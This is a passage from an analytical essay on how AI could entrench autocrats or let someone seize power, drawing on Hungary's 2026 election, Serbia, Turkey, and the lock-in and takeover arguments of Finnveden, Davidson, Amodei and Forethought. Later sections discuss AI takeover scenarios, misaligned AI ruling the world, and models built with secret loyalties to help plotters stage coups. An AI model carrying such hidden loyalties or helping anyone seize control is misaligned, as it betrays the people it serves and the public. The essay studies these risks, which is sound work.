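Two foreign companies, Google and Meta, also took away one of Orbán's advantages when they stopped carrying political advertising in the European Union in autumn 2025. In the first nine months of that year, Fidesz and its allies had spent €9.2 million on their platforms, 87% of the total that Political Capital counted for Hungary. Some of these advertisers got round the ban with new pages and fictional-looking videos, but this did not restore their earlier dominance.

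In March 2025 Hungary's parliament also restricted gatherings for LGBT rights and let the police use facial recognition to identify organisers and participants (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The police can now use it for all petty offences, which include attending a banned march (Hungarian Helsinki Committee, 2025). Marchers risked fines of nearly $600, according to Worthy News' *Budapest Police ‘Won’t Prosecute’ Pride Participants Despite Ban*. An estimated 200,000 to 300,000 people marched in Budapest that June anyway, according to ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, and the police then said they would not prosecute participants. Software could have helped issue the fines without street confrontations, much as Iran's camera warnings do. But Orbán's government would have been fining a couple of hundred thousand voters less than ten months before an election, which may be one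 reason it held back.

### Why Orbán left

Bálint Madlovics and Bálint Magyar, who study post-communist regimes, do not think Orbán conceded out of respect for the rules. (Bálint Magyar is a former education minister, not the Magyar who won the election.) In *The Defeat of Viktor Orbán's Mafia State* (2026), they point out that emergency law allowed him to postpone the vote or to annul it by alleging foreign interference. Either step would have set off mass protests, and he could not count on the security forces to suppress them. The police had already declined to break up the Pride march by force. Two captains, one of them a policeman, had publicly turned against the regime before the election, and one claimed that 90% of personnel wanted political change. Just before the vote, the government gave soldiers, police and intelligence officers a bonus of six months' pay. But unlike Iran's Revolutionary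 Guard, these forces had no lasting share in the regime's profits, so they had little reason to defend it.

The evidence is circumstantial. Nobody knows what Orbán would have ordered if he had trusted his officers, and a defeat on this scale inside the European Union may have been enough to make him accept it. The 90% figure is one defector's claim. Still, the account fits what happened in Romania in 1989 and Bangladesh in 2024, where rulers fell once soldiers would no longer act against a crowd.

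### Serbia, where the handover is unfinished

Serbia followed Hungary on 25 October 2026, when a student movement defeated Aleksandar Vučić's Serbian Progressive Party after nearly 14 years of dominance. The movement began after a canopy collapsed at Novi Sad railway station in November 2024, killing 16 people. Students led two years of protests over corruption and then ran their own list of candidates. Fakti.bg's *Student List Wins 140 Seats in Serbia’s Parliament* reports that the list won 53% of the valid votes and an absolute majority of the 250 seats. Vučić acknowledged defeat on election night but later accused his opponents of "revolutionary terror".

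In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbia's police and intelligence agency had unlocked activists' and journalists' phones with forensic equipment and installed spyware on some of them. The spyware may have frightened people, but it did not stop the movement, whose candidates were mostly academics, teachers and specialists with no significant political experience. A list of little-known candidates gives the secret police a less obvious target than a party built around one famous politician.

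EconoTimes' *Serbia's Student Movement Wins 140 Seats in National Election* (2026) describes the transfer of government as still unsettled in late November. The new parliament has to meet by 5 December, and an early presidential election follows on 27 December.

### Turkey, where courts may choose the candidates

Erdoğan has governed Turkey since 2003, first as prime minister and then as president. His strongest rival, Ekrem İmamoğlu, won the mayoralty of Istanbul in 2019. The electoral board annulled the result, but he won the repeat vote by a much larger margin. Police arrested him in March 2025 on corruption charges, which he denies. He had been due to announce a presidential bid within days, according to LB.ua's *Суд у Туреччині заборонив головному опоненту Ердогана займатися політикою* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays Bloomberg.

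That same month Istanbul University annulled his degree, and the constitution requires a president to hold one. Hürriyet Daily News' *Court hands prison term, political ban on İmamoğlu over CHP 2023 congress* reports that on 18 November 2026 a court sentenced him to two years and one month in prison and banned him from politics over alleged vote-buying at a congress of his party, the Republican People's Party (CHP). The ban takes effect only if higher courts confirm it. The article also reports that the highest administrative court upheld the annulment of his degree on 19 November. According to Outlook India's *Who Is Ekrem Imamoglu?* (2026), he is also on trial with about 400 other people in the corruption case.

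Courts have acted against the opposition party as well as its candidate. One annulled the CHP's congress and reinstated the party's former leader. The ousted leader, Özgür Özel, left with 90 members of parliament to found the New Party, now the main opposition force. LB.ua reports that the day before İmamoğlu was sentenced, the authorities appointed a trustee to run Sözcü, the last large opposition television channel. The judiciary denies acting under political pressure, and the complaint about the congress came from supporters of the former leader. But the timing of the arrest and the number of cases against elected opposition officials make that denial hard to accept.

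Almost none of this depended on AI. When police arrested İmamoğlu, the authorities restricted access to several social networks in Istanbul for nearly two days, which required only the cooperation of internet providers. If the courts keep him off the ballot, Turkey will have moved towards full authoritarianism by Levitsky and Way's test, though that test requires major candidates to be excluded *regularly*. Erdoğan's government can use prosecutors and judges to do what Orbán tried to do with videos.

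### Where AI would strengthen an elected incumbent

Legal repression takes skilled labour. Suppose an investigator needs six months to find a chargeable irregularity in one mayor's accounts. Ten investigators would need 20 years to get through 400 opposition mayors, so most mayors would be safe. Software that could read every contract and tax return might produce a list of possible offences in weeks, and prosecutors could then pursue whichever the government chose. The incumbent would have little to build. Sania and colleagues found that officials centralised administrative data and used them for law enforcement or political punishment under both democratic and autocratic governments. The incumbent would still need judges who would convict, which Erdoğan's government seems able to get but another government might not.

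AI could also remove the protection that obscurity gave Serbia's candidates, because a model can compile 250 dossiers almost as easily as one. It could make spying on a party harder to expose as well, because an automated operation would involve fewer people who might later talk to a journalist. In Hungary, Telex's *Inside the covert operation to bring down the party* (2026) describes how someone calling himself Henry tried to recruit a 19-year-old to report on Tisza and get into its computer systems. Nobody has established who Henry was. Átlátszó recounts that independent journalists suggested the secret service had run a political operation, while pro-government media told a radically different story. The independent account drew on an interview with a police captain, Bence Szabó.

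A bureaucracy of obedient software would matter even more than better spying. Orbán already had friendly broadcasters, a friendly election commission and emergency powers. If Madlovics and Magyar are right, he lacked a force that would confront crowds for him, which automated police would have provided. No government has automated police, but Hungary's experience is a reason to watch for them in countries whose leaders still hold elections.

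Better information could help an incumbent avoid defeat. Political Capital argues that Fidesz came to believe its own propaganda because friendly pollsters reassured its leaders instead of warning them. In Serbia, polling centres close to the government also put Vučić's list ahead, according to UA.News' *Former President Vučić declares victory for student list in Serbia*, but he lost an early election. An incumbent whose software estimated opinion accurately from private messages would know when to postpone a vote, or which rival to prosecute first.

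### Why the election is the check that matters

By 2026 Orbán had weakened most checks on his power other than elections, and he still lost office because he had left the main challenger on the ballot and the count honest. Elections have two effects that captured courts and broadcasters can't easily cancel. Before the vote, every fine or arrest may reduce the incumbent's support. Afterwards, soldiers and officials can see from the result how many people oppose him, more clearly than they could from any protest. Naunihal Singh found that soldiers in a coup try to end up on the winning side, and a landslide gives them good reason to think they know which side will win.

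The size of the margin also matters. Levitsky and Way put the fraud in Serbia's 2000 election and Ukraine's 2004 election at about 10% of the vote, enough to change the result while still leaving voting meaningful. Adding that many fake ballots to the loser's total would not have closed the gap in Hungary, or the gap of about 14 points in Serbia in 2026. Fidesz's own electoral system then worked against it, giving the winner 71% of the seats for 56% of the domestic list vote.

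An incumbent can escape this electoral check by excluding his strongest opponent before the vote, as Erdoğan may be doing, or by ignoring the result and suppressing the protests, as Alexander Lukashenko did in Belarus in 2020. AI that only improves his propaganda leaves voters able to remove him at the next election. AI that makes prosecutions easier or police more obedient may take that chance away, so it is more worrying than deepfakes, even though deepfakes are what Hungarians saw.

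Elections are still an unreliable safeguard. Erdoğan has kept winning them. Bukele is popular enough that he would probably win a fair one, so El Salvador won't find out whether an election can remove him until his support falls. An opposition victory doesn't guarantee democracy either. Levitsky and Way found that new authoritarians replaced the old ones in Georgia, Madagascar and Zambia. In Hungary, Péter Magyar's majority is large enough to change the constitution, as Orbán's was.

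### What the classification does to the comparison

An incumbent autocrat governs without free and fair elections that he could lose. Orbán's elections were unfair, but he lost one. If he had used AI to stay in office after losing in 2026, the classification of that act would depend on which part of the definition is applied. V-Dem looks at fairness and classes his regime as an electoral autocracy, so by its standard he would have been entrenching himself. If the test is whether a ruler can lose, he held no unchecked power until he refused to leave, and the refusal would have been a self-coup.

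The choice can reverse which outcome appears more likely. As an invented example, suppose that 30 of V-Dem's 92 autocracies are competitive and that in the other 62 the ruler can't lose an election. Suppose also that over several decades AI makes rulers irremovable in 20% of those 62 countries, 5% of the 87 democracies and 30% of the competitive regimes, where incumbents partly control the state and fear losing.

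| | Competitive regimes count as autocracies | Competitive regimes count as places where nobody has yet seized power |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenchments | 12 + 9 = 21 | 12 |
| New seizures | 4 | 4 + 9 = 13 |

Entrenchment is about five times as common as seizure under one classification and slightly less common under the other, although the events are the same in both. Seizure leads under the second only if competitive regimes supply at least nine cases, because entrenchment leads by eight across the other two groups. If AI made only 10% of the rulers of competitive regimes irremovable, entrenchment would lead under both classifications, by 15 to 4 and 12 to 7.

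The historical rates also depend on how autocracy is defined. V-Dem's ratings give Hungary a democratic breakdown around 2018 and, if the recovery holds, the end of an autocracy after 2026. If a regime is autocratic only when its ruler cannot lose an election, Hungary had neither, because voters eventually removed its long and unfair government. Such differences probably help explain why V-Dem counted almost twice as many democratic breakdowns as Polity. Excluding competitive regimes, which can lose elections, would also make autocracies look more durable on average, even if AI had no effect.

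The labels matter especially for two large countries, India and the United States. V-Dem classifies India as an electoral autocracy, though the ruling party lost its parliamentary majority in the 2024 election. Scholars also dispute whether the United States now belongs in the category. Levitsky and Way have argued since 2025 that it does, because the government uses the state against its critics. V-Dem still rates it an electoral democracy, and others point out that the opposition continues to win elections.

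A researcher could count cases without labeling them entrenchment or seizure by recording the dates of two events. The first is when a ruler's ban on the opponent most likely to beat him becomes final, and the second is when he loses an election but stays in office. Hungary has had neither. Turkey may have the first when its higher courts rule on İmamoğlu's ban.

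## The harm of closing off democratization

If Viktor Orbán had found a way to stay in office after losing Hungary's election in April 2026, most Hungarians would have noticed little difference that summer. But they would have lost the government they had elected, and possibly the ability to ever elect another. Entrenchment harms people who already live under an autocrat in the same way. Their repression continues, and they lose the chance that they or their children would have become free.

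Some of that repression would have happened without AI. The harm that AI adds starts when the regime would otherwise have given way to a democracy, and it includes every arrest, censored newspaper and missed election from then on. Nobody can observe that date, so any estimate of the harm depends on what people would probably have had without AI.

### Measuring the loss

Suppose a dictatorship has a 2.4% chance of becoming a democracy each year, roughly the historical rate. Ignoring relapses, its people could expect about 21 years of democracy in the next 50. If AI cut the chance to 0.6%, they could expect about 7. They would lose 14 years of self-government on average, although in three cases out of ten they would lose none, because the country would have stayed undemocratic for all 50 years anyway.

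The harm of closing off democratization therefore depends on how likely a regime was to democratize as well as how cruel it is. AI that secures a mild dictatorship on the verge of reform could take away more years of freedom than AI that secures a brutal one nobody expected to fall, though each lost year would be worse under the brutal one.

Democratization can also be closed off without anyone noticing. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines a feature of the world as locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. By that definition, a country's politics could become locked in without any visible change. Repression might even ease, since a ruler who no longer fears revolt has less need to imprison people.

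Closing off democratization can harm people even if their regime would never have fallen, because the possibility of falling restrains rulers. The economist Ludwig von Mises took an extreme version of this view, arguing that the threat of revolution forces dictators to choose the same policies as a democracy. Bryan Caplan criticized that version in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (2008). The weaker claim, that fear of revolt restrains rulers somewhat, has better support. For example, welfare spending grew more slowly in the Chinese counties Xu studied once they had surveillance systems.

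### Splits, protests and negotiated reform

Autocracies end in a few ways, and AI would affect each differently. Splits in the ruling coalition have removed more dictators than popular revolts have. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish rebellions that a regime's essential supporters start or permit from rebellions that succeed even though those supporters stay loyal. If AI did the supporters' work, rebellions of the first kind would disappear.

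Coups rarely lead straight to freedom, so an end to coups would harm the population less than their number suggests. The greater harm would be that rulers had less reason to accept an election before a rival overthrew them. Coups remain possible as long as people with their own interests run the ruler's security systems.

Mass protest has a better record, but AI could make it less likely to succeed by finding the organisers and replacing soldiers who might refuse to fire. Finnveden and colleagues estimate the cost of an extreme form of surveillance, in which a human-level AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, renting enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or nearly $90,000 a year per person watched. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. After a decade of such declines, watching one person for a year would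 cost $300 to $15,000, and watching a country of ten million would cost $3 billion to $150 billion. A rich state could afford the lower figure. No ruler can buy this surveillance yet, because it requires AI that can judge what it sees as well as a person would.

Privately owned weapons probably wouldn't make up for the lost protection. Von Knebel reports little correlation worldwide between an armed citizenry and democracy. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but they still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi in 2011. Whether the ruler's own forces will confront a crowd has usually mattered more, as it did in Bangladesh in 2024.

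Negotiated reform is probably the most valuable way out of autocracy. Von Knebel cites research finding that most past transitions to democracy were led by the regime or agreed between rulers and opponents, and that the countries that made them were unusually unlikely to return to autocracy. Fear of revolt gave some rulers a reason to reform. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who introduced electoral reform in the 1830s, is supposed to have said that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Von Knebel doubts that this fear was the main cause of modern democracy, and gives more weight to rulers' need for soldiers, taxes and educated workers. AI could reduce that need as well as the fear of revolt.

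Outsiders would find it hard to detect that this route to democracy had closed, because a reform that a ruler never considered, unlike a failed uprising, leaves no evidence. The ruler could still choose reform out of conviction, or because foreign governments offered him something for it.

### Succession and the outside example

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan asks why the worst regimes of the twentieth century ended so soon. Totalitarian regimes try to remake human nature and control almost every part of life, while authoritarian ones mostly want to stay in power. The totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians. Military defeat ended Nazi rule, but Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their systems moderated under their successors. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's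 slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping let Chinese peasants farm largely for themselves. Mikhail Gorbachev began moderate reforms in the 1980s and lost control of them.

Caplan argues that these systems were most secure when their performance was worst, while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform came when conditions were comparatively good. He thinks the systems changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because the systems had failed. The Soviet leadership could have avoided reform by promoting only hard-liners.

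Senior officials lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could prevent this comparison by isolating itself, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would then stop learning from other countries and fall behind, perhaps so far that those countries could remove it at little risk. Caplan writes in *What the Future Holds*, a post on his blog Bet On It, that "succession is the key to longevity", but that totalitarian states have to expose possible successors to demoralising influences to keep up.

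Caplan expected better surveillance to help a regime root out dissent but not to make it last longer, because it would do little to expose the secret sceptics inside the party, whom he saw as the real threat. He looked to future brain scans, psychiatric drugs and genetic screening for that. But the surveillance he had in mind was devices like the two-way television in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which watches what people do. Amodei expects AI to infer opinions that people have never stated, which is closer to what Caplan expected of brain scans. Even so, such AI might not have stopped Gorbachev. Historians still disagree about what he intended, and the software could have detected only the views he held when his colleagues chose him as leader.

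A ruler's successor may also be milder for reasons unrelated to belief. A contributor to Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* suggests that a dictator destroys everyone nearly as ruthless as himself, so only gentler people are left when he dies. North Korea may differ because a ruling family can groom an equally brutal heir, though another contributor doubts that family succession selects for brutality. If AI did the repressing, a mild heir could hold on to power without being ruthless, but he could also choose to relax the repression.

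Longer lives would also make a dictator's death a rarer opening for democratization. Caplan thinks that Stalin and Mao might still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that suggests the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. Both can be true because most dictators lose power before they die of old age. If AI protected rulers from coups and revolts, many more would rule until they died of old age, and ending ageing would then extend the average rule by far more than four years.

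Caplan's argument fits Stalin's Russia better than most of today's autocracies. He says authoritarian regimes face only a weak version of the dilemma, because many provide reasonable prosperity and officials who travel abroad come home only mildly demoralised. Equatorial Guinea has been an autocracy under two rulers. In such countries, the ruler's death offered little chance of democratization even before AI.

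Of the ways autocracies end, defeat and outside pressure may be the ones AI does least to prevent. Japan had almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. If AI could do a country's research, an isolated regime might no longer need to borrow foreign ideas, which would ease Caplan's dilemma. But most autocrats would still depend on foreign suppliers of AI. AI might even make outside pressure more effective. Amodei wants democracies' intelligence services to use it to weaken autocracies from within.

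Caplan thinks the risk of lasting totalitarianism depends heavily on whether other countries exist. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last another thousand, though he admits this is partly guesswork. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25% if it falls to one. Nick Bostrom suggested to him that a breakthrough in AI could let one country subjugate the others. Caplan thought modern communications made it highly implausible that the country could keep its monopoly on the technology long enough to do so.

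### Preserving a ruler's goals after his death

The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to stop Egyptians from worshipping any god except Aten. He had workmen erase the names of other gods and put up monuments with names that described them as everlasting. After he died, the old religion gradually returned, and many of the monuments came down. A modern ruler can leave a constitution or a chosen heir, but he depends on living people to interpret and carry out his wishes.

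Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove this dependence. They mean AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. Their argument has several steps:

- An AI system could store a ruler's goals in far more detail than a text can. Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about a dilemma that modern technology has created, but an AI that had learned a ruler's views thoroughly could give judgments on new cases. A more speculative method would be to emulate his brain.
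- Copies in many places, which computers regularly compare, would keep random damage from changing the stored goals.
- An AI still has to learn about the world, and learning might alter its goals. For important decisions the institution could start fresh copies from the original state, give them the evidence in different orders and let them vote. Other copies could supervise and test the systems that do daily work.
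- Loyal AI could do every job on which the institution's survival depends, including surveillance and defence, so that nobody could bring it down by refusing to work.

They claim that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, but they say little about how likely this is to happen. They are confident about the storage and the defence, but less confident that the AI would stay loyal, because they can't rule out every way its goals might drift. They also assume that people solve alignment, at least for AI of roughly human ability. Otherwise, they think misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world.

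The largest assumption behind the argument that an institution could last for millions of years is that it would face no serious rival, because most of the world's economic and military powers would have agreed to create it. A dictator of one country would be in a much weaker position. The table lists the four past causes of instability that Finnveden and colleagues discuss and explains why each could persist under such a dictator.

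| Cause of change | How it could end | Why it could persist in one country |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | One government or alliance dominates the world | Rival states remain |
| Ageing and death | Medicine stops ageing, or AI that never dies carries on the ruler's goals | His successors may be able to switch the AI off |
| Technology that favours new values | Nothing important is left to invent, or the regime is too far ahead for any invention to help its opponents | Inventions keep arriving from abroad |
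| Rebellion | Loyal AI does all the essential work and outnumbers everyone else | People still do some of that work |

The forum post *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* questions how such a regime could survive for more than a hundred generations. A reply suggests that a government might use genetic engineering to make people docile, and warns against trusting arguments from slow biological evolution when technology is so unpredictable. The disagreement matters for the very long term, but a regime could do great harm in far less time. A ruler also wouldn't need a permanent design at the start. He could secure his rule for a few decades and use that time to secure it for centuries.

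The same methods could protect freedom. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every change except those that people make through democratic voting or moral reflection. On this view, lock-in is harmful because it removes the ability to correct a mistake.

### What people lose with self-government

The harm from entrenchment depends heavily on which countries it affects. Democracy Without Borders, a campaigning organisation, notes that by V-Dem's 2026 figures four of the five most populous countries are autocracies: China, India, Indonesia and Pakistan. China alone has 1.4 billion people, so entrenchment there would affect far more people than entrenchment in dozens of small dictatorships. It would also affect people not yet born, and more of them the longer the regime lasts. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* focuses mainly on this harm, describing a future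 that could stay oppressive indefinitely when it might have been prosperous.

Part of the harm is economic. Von Knebel cites research that found income per person rose by about 20% after countries democratised, although economists disagree about whether democracies are better at innovation. Someone who cares only about welfare can add such gains to the benefit for prisoners who would have been freed, and compare the total with the harm a transition would do.

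Caplan describes a case in which that calculation might show almost no harm. If drugs or genetic engineering made a population docile, a totalitarian government could achieve its aims without much brutality, because people would want to do what it asked. AI propaganda as strong as Amodei imagines could have a similar effect. Those who value self-government for itself would say these people have suffered a great wrong, since a government has decided what they will want and they can no longer reject it. Someone who thinks only experiences matter could reply that a contented population has lost nothing. Evidence about AI will not settle this moral disagreement.

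Both sides can also value self-government because it lets people remove a ruler they once supported. A popular ruler who abolishes elections takes little from his supporters at first, but they can no longer vote him out if they change their minds. They may have had good reasons to give up power and later find they were wrong, or the ruler may change. Amodei argues that powerful AI raises the stakes so much that autocracy may become an unacceptable form of government, as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution. He thinks some uses of AI for mass surveillance and propaganda should count as crimes against humanity.

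### Would democracy have come, and would it have helped?

If democratisation had already stalled, AI would be preventing few transitions to democracy that would otherwise have happened. Nord and colleagues find that 74% of the world's population now lives in autocracies, up from half in 2005, and that the share living in countries that are becoming more autocratic rose from 9% to 41% over the same period. WEXFO's *V-Dem 2026 freedom of expression under historic pressure* (2026) reports that democracy for the average person is back at its 1978 level, which nearly wipes out the gains of the wave of democratisation that began in the 1970s.

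The population figures changed mostly because democracies broke down, above all India, and the change doesn't show that autocracies have stopped ending. Democracy Without Borders reports that V-Dem's previous survey found 19 countries becoming more democratic and 45 becoming less so. Hungary has changed its government since then. But suppose the pessimists are right and the yearly chance of democratisation has halved, to 1.2%. People living under autocracy could then expect about 12 years of democracy in the next 50. If AI cut the yearly chance to a quarter of 1.2%, they would lose about 9 of those years, compared with 14 in the first example. The loss per person is smaller from this worse starting point, but the breakdowns mean that more people now need a way out of autocracy.

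Others point out that some autocracies govern well. UTS's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026) mentions that the V-Dem total includes Singapore and Vietnam, and many Singaporeans would not want to trade their government for a poorer democracy's. For them, closing off democratization could do little harm over the next decade. But when autocrats govern well, it is often because of pressures that AI might remove. Oman's rulers probably built a welfare state because they feared revolt. Caplan adds that countries compete for people and capital, which pushes governments to treat their citizens well, and a ruler whose revenue came from AI would need less of both. Stalin and Mao stayed secure through famines, so a regime's survival doesn't guarantee that it will keep governing well.

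The most serious doubt is about what follows an autocrat. Jeane Kirkpatrick, later Ronald Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, argued during the Carter presidency that in places like Iran the United States could either back an authoritarian regime as the lesser evil or destabilise it and get a much worse totalitarian one. The American Interest's *Why We Need Totalitarianism* (2015) judged her more right than wrong. Syria's uprising of 2011 led to more than a decade of war before Asad fell. If AI had prevented that war by keeping him in power, many Syrians who died in it would still be alive.

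The 2.4% rate counts only moves to democracy, so it already excludes cases where one dictator replaces another. It doesn't account for deaths during the transition to democracy. A full estimate would have to subtract those deaths and add the ones that continued autocracy causes. By the estimates Caplan uses, Mao's government killed about 65 million people in peacetime.

Whether AI prevents good or bad transitions depends on which routes out of autocracy it closes. Negotiated reform has the best record of producing democracy, but it could be among the first routes to close because it depends on rulers fearing and needing their people. Foreign war would remain possible, as would a coup by whoever controls the security software. Having lost its most peaceful routes to democracy, a country could be left with those that most often lead to another dictator.

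## Why a seizure in a leading AI democracy is judged worse, and the objections

The subjects of an entrenched autocrat lose their chance of freedom, but most of the harm stays within the country. If AI secures Alexander Lukashenko's rule in Belarus, Poles and Lithuanians can still vote out their own governments. Writers who think a new seizure of power would be worse usually have in mind a democracy that leads the world in AI, which at present means the United States. They fear that its new ruler could dominate other countries, that people under other autocrats would lose a powerful ally, that he could rule without human supporters, and that someone willing to seize power would be unusually cruel. The fear of worldwide domination distinguishes the two outcomes most clearly, because an existing autocracy could also end up with a cruel ruler who needs no human supporters.

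### From one country to the rest of the world

Forethought argues that very fast AI progress might give one country extreme dominance, so that whoever staged a coup there could "effectively seize control over the rest of the world". The country would first have to gain a decisive lead, and its new ruler would then have to use that lead against other countries.

Amodei thinks a lead in AI could become decisive because each generation can help build the next, so the leader may pull further ahead. He calls this a "runaway advantage". Other countries could try to defend themselves with their own drones or better cybersecurity, but he thinks these defences would work only if they had AI of similar strength. He compares countries without it to mice at war with humans.

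Nuclear weapons are an obstacle, since a country facing conquest could threaten to use them. Amodei isn't sure they would still deter an attacker. Powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. A ruler might also take over other countries through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. Amodei concedes that none of this may be feasible. Even a small chance that a few warheads would survive might deter an attacker, so the AI would have to work almost perfectly.

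A ruler could also help his clients seize power abroad. Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a podcast interview with Davidson, raises the possibility that a country with advanced AI could instigate coups elsewhere by exporting systems with secret loyalties, or by giving one foreign politician exclusive access to its best AI. America's allies would be most vulnerable, because they buy the most American military equipment.

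The other route to domination is economic. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that large economies have grown at roughly steady rates, so a country's share of world output changes slowly. If AI and robots could do all work, a country could spend its output on more of them, which would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger, so the largest economy would grow fastest and could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output.

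Countries that trade with one another would grow together, so a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others combined. The United States produces about a quarter. But Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar increase would take the American share to about 70%.

Forethought thinks the strongest objection is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. For example, American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, which would leave Germany with the robots. To prevent this, Washington would have to ban profitable sales to friendly democracies, which many Americans would oppose. A small group could impose such a ban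 more easily after a coup if its obedient AI ran the government and much of the economy. A dictator might therefore pursue dominance that an elected government could achieve but would not want.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects a leader's technology to become harder to copy once AI systems do the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could get inside. They think even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, unless other countries attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo. That is a large exception, because countries facing permanent subordination would have good reason to do both.

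An executive might try to reach the same position through his company. The government would have to allow it, and the company would need a monopoly on frontier AI and more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion, its capital would have to double every month for nine months. Forethought's author first thought this unlikely but later found it more plausible, because AI that had already improved itself might build factories faster.

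Forethought calls these conclusions tentative, sets aside the possibility of military intervention, and notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much. A country can also be much richer than another without ruling it. The American economy is already more than a thousand times the size of Equatorial Guinea's, and Obiang still governs there.

### The states that restrain other autocrats

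A dictator in Washington could harm people abroad without dominating them. Amodei sees democracies with advanced AI as the main counterweight to autocracies. They can help defend countries under attack, such as Ukraine. He thinks they could also contain autocracies and limit their worst abuses if they were clearly ahead in AI.

If the leading democracy fell, the world would move closer to the rival autocratic spheres that Amodei fears. Dissidents would have fewer places to flee to. Officials in closed regimes would have fewer free and prosperous countries to compare with their own, a comparison that Caplan thinks helped end communist rule.

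It is hard to say how much people would lose, because the United States hasn't consistently opposed autocrats, as its dealings with the Gulf monarchies show. Other democracies would also remain, though none is close to the United States in AI. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the fall of American democracy kept one in twenty of the 6 billion people who live in autocracies from becoming free. That would be 300 million people, almost as many as live in the United States.

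Amodei's remedy also raises the stakes of a seizure, because whoever took over a democracy would inherit the AI and weapons it had acquired to contain autocracies. Amodei acknowledges this by comparing democracies to an immune system that can turn on the body it protects. He wants democracies to ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and to ensure that no small group can operate a drone army without others' cooperation.

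### A ruler with no coalition

Someone who used AI to replace every soldier and official could also discard the accomplices who helped him take over. Forethought warns that this could lead to atrocities, and Amodei points out that people often have limits on how inhumane they will be.

This would make a seizure worse than entrenchment mainly at the beginning. Someone who overthrew a large democracy with an automated army would have that army from the first day. An existing autocrat who adopted AI one ministry at a time would depend on generals and party officials for years, though he could discard them later. An elected president who removed checks on his power step by step would probably still need his party, too.

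A coalition doesn't always make a ruler milder either. Iran's Revolutionary Guard shares in the regime's profits and has helped crush the regime's opponents. A ruler who needed no coalition would have fewer people to reward at the population's expense, but also nobody to stop him.

### Who would seize power

The argument about character comes from *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note shared for feedback. Davidson compares a person taking over the world with AI to AI systems taking over on their own, and leans towards thinking the person would be worse.

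People vary enormously in how kind they are, and he expects those who seize power to be more likely than others to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). Some might be sadistic or want revenge, and so cause suffering for its own sake. He thinks AI systems are less likely to do this, because developers try to train them to behave well, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans. He also expects people to make more disastrous mistakes than AI systems would, though a ruler who followed good AI advice could avoid many of them.

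Davidson also sees a reason for hope, which is that people with these traits often do harm because it gets them something. A dictator may torture opponents because he fears them, or steal because he has to pay his supporters. Someone who already ruled the world, with advanced technology and abundant wealth, would have less to gain from mistreating anyone and might behave better once he felt secure. But this would apply equally to an existing autocrat whom AI had made secure.

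A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people who had discussed the question earlier reached the opposite conclusion, that a human takeover would probably be better than an AI one.

Neither view settles whether a new dictator would be worse than an existing one, because some existing autocrats also went through a selection process. Obiang ran a notorious prison before he overthrew his uncle. A hereditary monarch may never have had to defeat anyone. Davidson's argument therefore gives a reason to expect someone who seizes power to be worse than a Gulf king, but not worse than Obiang.

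AI might also change what kind of person succeeds in seizing power. Traditional plotters have to intimidate and deceive many people. An executive who planted a secret loyalty in his company's models would need technical judgement and patience more than a talent for bullying. Reeves, the official in Forethought's story, thinks he is preventing a disaster, but a seizure of this kind could favour people so sure of their own judgement that they feel entitled to override everyone else's.

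A world ruler of average character could still do great harm. He would never have to defend his views in public, and nobody with different values would have enough power to bargain with him. If he were wrong about something important, the mistake would affect the whole world. One reply is that AI-written persuasion may damage public debate even where power is divided. Another is that a wise ruler could set up institutions to test his own opinions, but he would have to choose to limit himself, and he could abolish those institutions when they disagreed with him.

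### When a seizure is worse in expectation

A rough calculation can combine these arguments by comparing how many people each outcome would be expected to deprive of self-government. On this measure, a seizure is worse when

p_s × (n_home + g × n_world) > p_e × n_e × c

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_s | Chance that someone uses AI to seize power in the leading democracy | 5% | Guess |
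| n_home | People in that country | 0.34 billion | US population |
| g | Chance that the seizure, once it has happened, becomes worldwide | Unknown | To be calculated |
| n_world | People in all other countries | 7.9 billion | World population |
| p_e | Chance that AI entrenches a given group of autocracies | 50% | Guess |
| n_e | People in those autocracies | 1 billion | A choice about which countries to include |
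| c | Share of them who would otherwise have become free | 0.3 | Guess |

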